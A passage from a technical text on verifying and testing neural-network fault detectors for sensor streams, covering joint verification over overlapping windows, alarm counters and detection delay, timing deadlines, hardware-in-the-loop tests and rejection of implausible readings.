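52 × 34 = 1,768

different readings. Treating the windows as separate inputs would require 3 × 1,664 = 4,992 variables, and it would let one reading have three different values at once.

A detector with one sensor shows what this can change. Suppose it reports a fault when the reading rises by more than 1 in a single step, so that a false alarm occurs when

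m₁ = x₁ − x₀ − 1

is positive. The true readings are all 0, and ε = 0.6. A disturbance of −0.6 followed by 0.6 gives m₁ = 0.2, so the detector is not robust in a single window. A second false alarm would need m₂ = x₂ − x₁ − 1 to be positive as well. But

m₁ + m₂ = x₂ − x₀ − 2 ≤ −0.8,

so both can't be positive, and a counter of two rules out false alarms. A verifier with separate variables would miss this, because it could set x₁ to 0.6 in the first window and −0.6 in the second.

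If the detector instead adds the two readings, with m₁ = x₁ + x₀ − 1, a constant offset of 0.6 makes the sum 0.2 in every window after subtracting 1. No counter can then prevent a false alarm, and joint verification would find this counterexample.

To verify a real detector with a counter of three, an engineer can build a network from three copies of it, each reading a different window of 32 consecutive time steps out of 34. The verifier then searches for an input on which all three copies report a fault. If none exists, those three windows cannot raise a false alarm.

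The combined network has up to three times as many unstable ReLUs, so the proof can take much longer. Convolutional detectors can avoid some of this increase because successive windows share filter positions, and the verifier can encode each shared position once if the layer does not pad the edges of the window. For example, a filter three steps long has 30 positions in a 32-step window. Three successive windows have 90 positions in total, but only 32 are distinct.

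A counter of three raises the alarm when three consecutive windows indicate a fault, so an engineer can rule out a missed fault by verifying each window separately, without a joint proof. If the verifier proves that the detector indicates a fault in windows 12, 13 and 14 after the start of a recorded fault, for any disturbance within ε, the alarm must come by window 14. Ordinary local robustness proofs therefore give an upper limit on the detection delay.

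The order of the proved windows matters as much as their number. Pal and colleagues verified their estimators at each of 100 consecutive time steps and reported the results as percentages. With 90 per cent of steps proved, a fault detector that needs three detections in a row would be guaranteed to raise an alarm by step 3 if the first three steps were among those proved, but only by step 33 if the ten unproved steps were 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 30.

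Fink and colleagues also consider whether an attacker can prolong a run of errors. Once the earlier disturbed readings are fixed, the attacker can change only the newest ones, which are 52 values for a Tennessee Eastman detector. Proving that no such change prolongs the run is an ordinary local robustness problem. Unlike the joint proof, which covers all histories of disturbances, this proof covers only the fixed one.

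Another kind of guarantee concerns the average over a whole stream. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each reading. If the disturbance has an average Euclidean size e per time step and the window has w steps, the expected loss of accuracy is at most

w · erf(e / (2√2 σ)),

where erf is the error function. Their method needs only one noisy copy of the input, so even a small chip could run it. The bound holds for streams of any length, and also for an attacker who alters the same reading differently in every window.

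For long windows, though, the bound is weak. With w = 32 and σ = 1, changing each of the 52 channels by 0.015 gives a bound of 1.38 on the drop in accuracy, which can't exceed 1 anyway. If one sensor is wrong by 2 at one step in every thousand, the bound is 2.6 percentage points, only slightly tighter than the 3.2 points from counting the 32 affected windows. The bound also covers only average accuracy, so all the errors could still fall in one long run, the case that alarm logic handles worst.

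### Meeting the deadline

Suppose a new window arrives every h seconds and the device needs at most C seconds to process one, with C no larger than h. If a proof guarantees an alarm by the Kth window after a fault begins, the alarm comes within K·h + C seconds. If C exceeds h, windows queue up or the device has to skip some. A network that takes 50 milliseconds per window, when a new one arrives every 43 milliseconds, is 7 seconds behind after 1,000 windows if it skips none.

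C has to be a worst case, but published timings often aren't. *Tin-Tin* times each pass through its networks with the microcontroller's clocks, then averages over 100 training iterations. An average can hide a missed deadline. If 99 windows take 40 milliseconds and one takes 140, the average is 41, which is still under 43.

Programmable logic, a chip with circuits that engineers can configure for a particular task, can process data much faster than a microcontroller. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) cites a programmable-logic system that looks for anomalies in thousands of flight-test channels in real time. *FPGA-Accelerated Real-Time Beam Emission Spectroscopy Diagnostics at DIII-D* (2025) gives 5.28 microseconds as the time a network takes to sort plasma signals into four classes. That figure comes from a report produced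 by the software that generates the circuit, so it excludes delays in the sensor and the data link.

Long tests on the device are necessary but leave some doubt. The bearing chip processes about 138,000 windows a day. If none overran in a day of testing, and overruns are independent, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 138,000, or about three late answers a day.

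### Tests on the target hardware

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the real device to a recorded or simulated machine. The tester can play a recording into the analogue-to-digital converter as a voltage, which tests the filter, the converter, the sampling clock and the code. Writing the digital values into the device's memory skips the first three but gives the network exactly the same input every time. If the device gives the right answers when a recording is written to memory but wrong ones when it is played as a voltage, the problem is somewhere before the network.

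A reasonable procedure is:

1. Write clean, noisy and adversarial recordings into memory and compare every score with the reference model. Integer code should match an integer reference exactly, while floating-point code needs a tolerance for rounding error.
2. Play the same recordings into the converter, and save the codes it produces.
3. Record the time from the start of each fault to the alarm, the number of class changes while the machine's condition stays the same, and the longest processing time.
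4. Repeat the test while the device also runs its other tasks, such as sending data by radio.

The adversarial recordings should be continuous signals, with each reading altered once. An attack computed separately for each window would give several values to a reading shared by several windows, but a voltage has only one value at a time. The filter may also weaken the disturbance. The saved codes show whether it reached the network at its intended size. If the windows don't overlap, the tester should start the signal at different moments, because the attack may work only when it lines up with the start of a window.

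Published tests of fault detectors on real boards cover parts of this procedure. *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Electrical Faults and Power Quality Disturbances* (2026) runs a convolutional detector for aircraft power systems on programmable logic, with a desktop computer connected to the board by Ethernet. This tests the network on its target chip, but data sent over Ethernet bypass the sensor's converter. Costa and Pinto attacked networks on a microcontroller, but their inputs were separate images, so there was no detection delay or alarm flicker to measure.

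*FaultGene* (2026), which studies self-driving vehicles, injects the widest range of faults. It delays sensor data, drops frames that arrive too late, simulates misaligned sensors and flips individual bits in processor registers. Fault detectors should also be tested with lost data, which can change the input by far more than ε. If the device loses one sample and joins the samples on either side, part of the window shifts by one step. For a 1,000 Hz vibration sampled 12,000 times a second, that shift changes a reading by up to 52 per cent of the vibration's amplitude.

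### Rejecting implausible readings

The device can also check readings before the detector uses them, and reject any that fall outside the sensor's range, change faster than the machine can, or disagree with a second sensor. These checks catch broken wires and stuck sensors.

Even a very accurate check can reject too much healthy data. If it wrongly rejects one healthy reading in a thousand, independently of the others, then with 52 sensors it rejects at least one reading in about 5 per cent of time steps. If the device then discards every window that contains a rejected reading, it loses 81 per cent of healthy windows. To lose only 1 per cent, the check must wrongly reject no more than about six healthy readings in a million.

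*Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) studies checks that compare each measurement with a model's prediction. A tighter threshold limits what an attacker can do unnoticed but causes more false alarms. In practice, successive prediction errors are seldom independent, so calculations that assume independence give the wrong false-alarm rate. The paper therefore simulates the healthy system at many thresholds, tabulates the false-alarm rates and picks the threshold from the table.

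A tighter threshold can also make the detector easier to verify. If the device rejects every input whose readings differ by more than τ, the proof only has to cover inputs whose readings differ by τ or less. The device must then run exactly the check used in the proof, including its rounding.

The designer also has to decide what the device does after rejecting a reading. If it repeats its last answer, a broken sensor can leave it reporting "normal" indefinitely. If it substitutes the last good reading, a growing fault may no longer show in that channel. A separate "sensor fault" output avoids both problems, though each false rejection then sends someone to inspect a healthy sensor. The limits for rejecting a reading should come from what the sensor can physically measure, since limits based on healthy recordings could reject the extreme readings that a severe fault produces.
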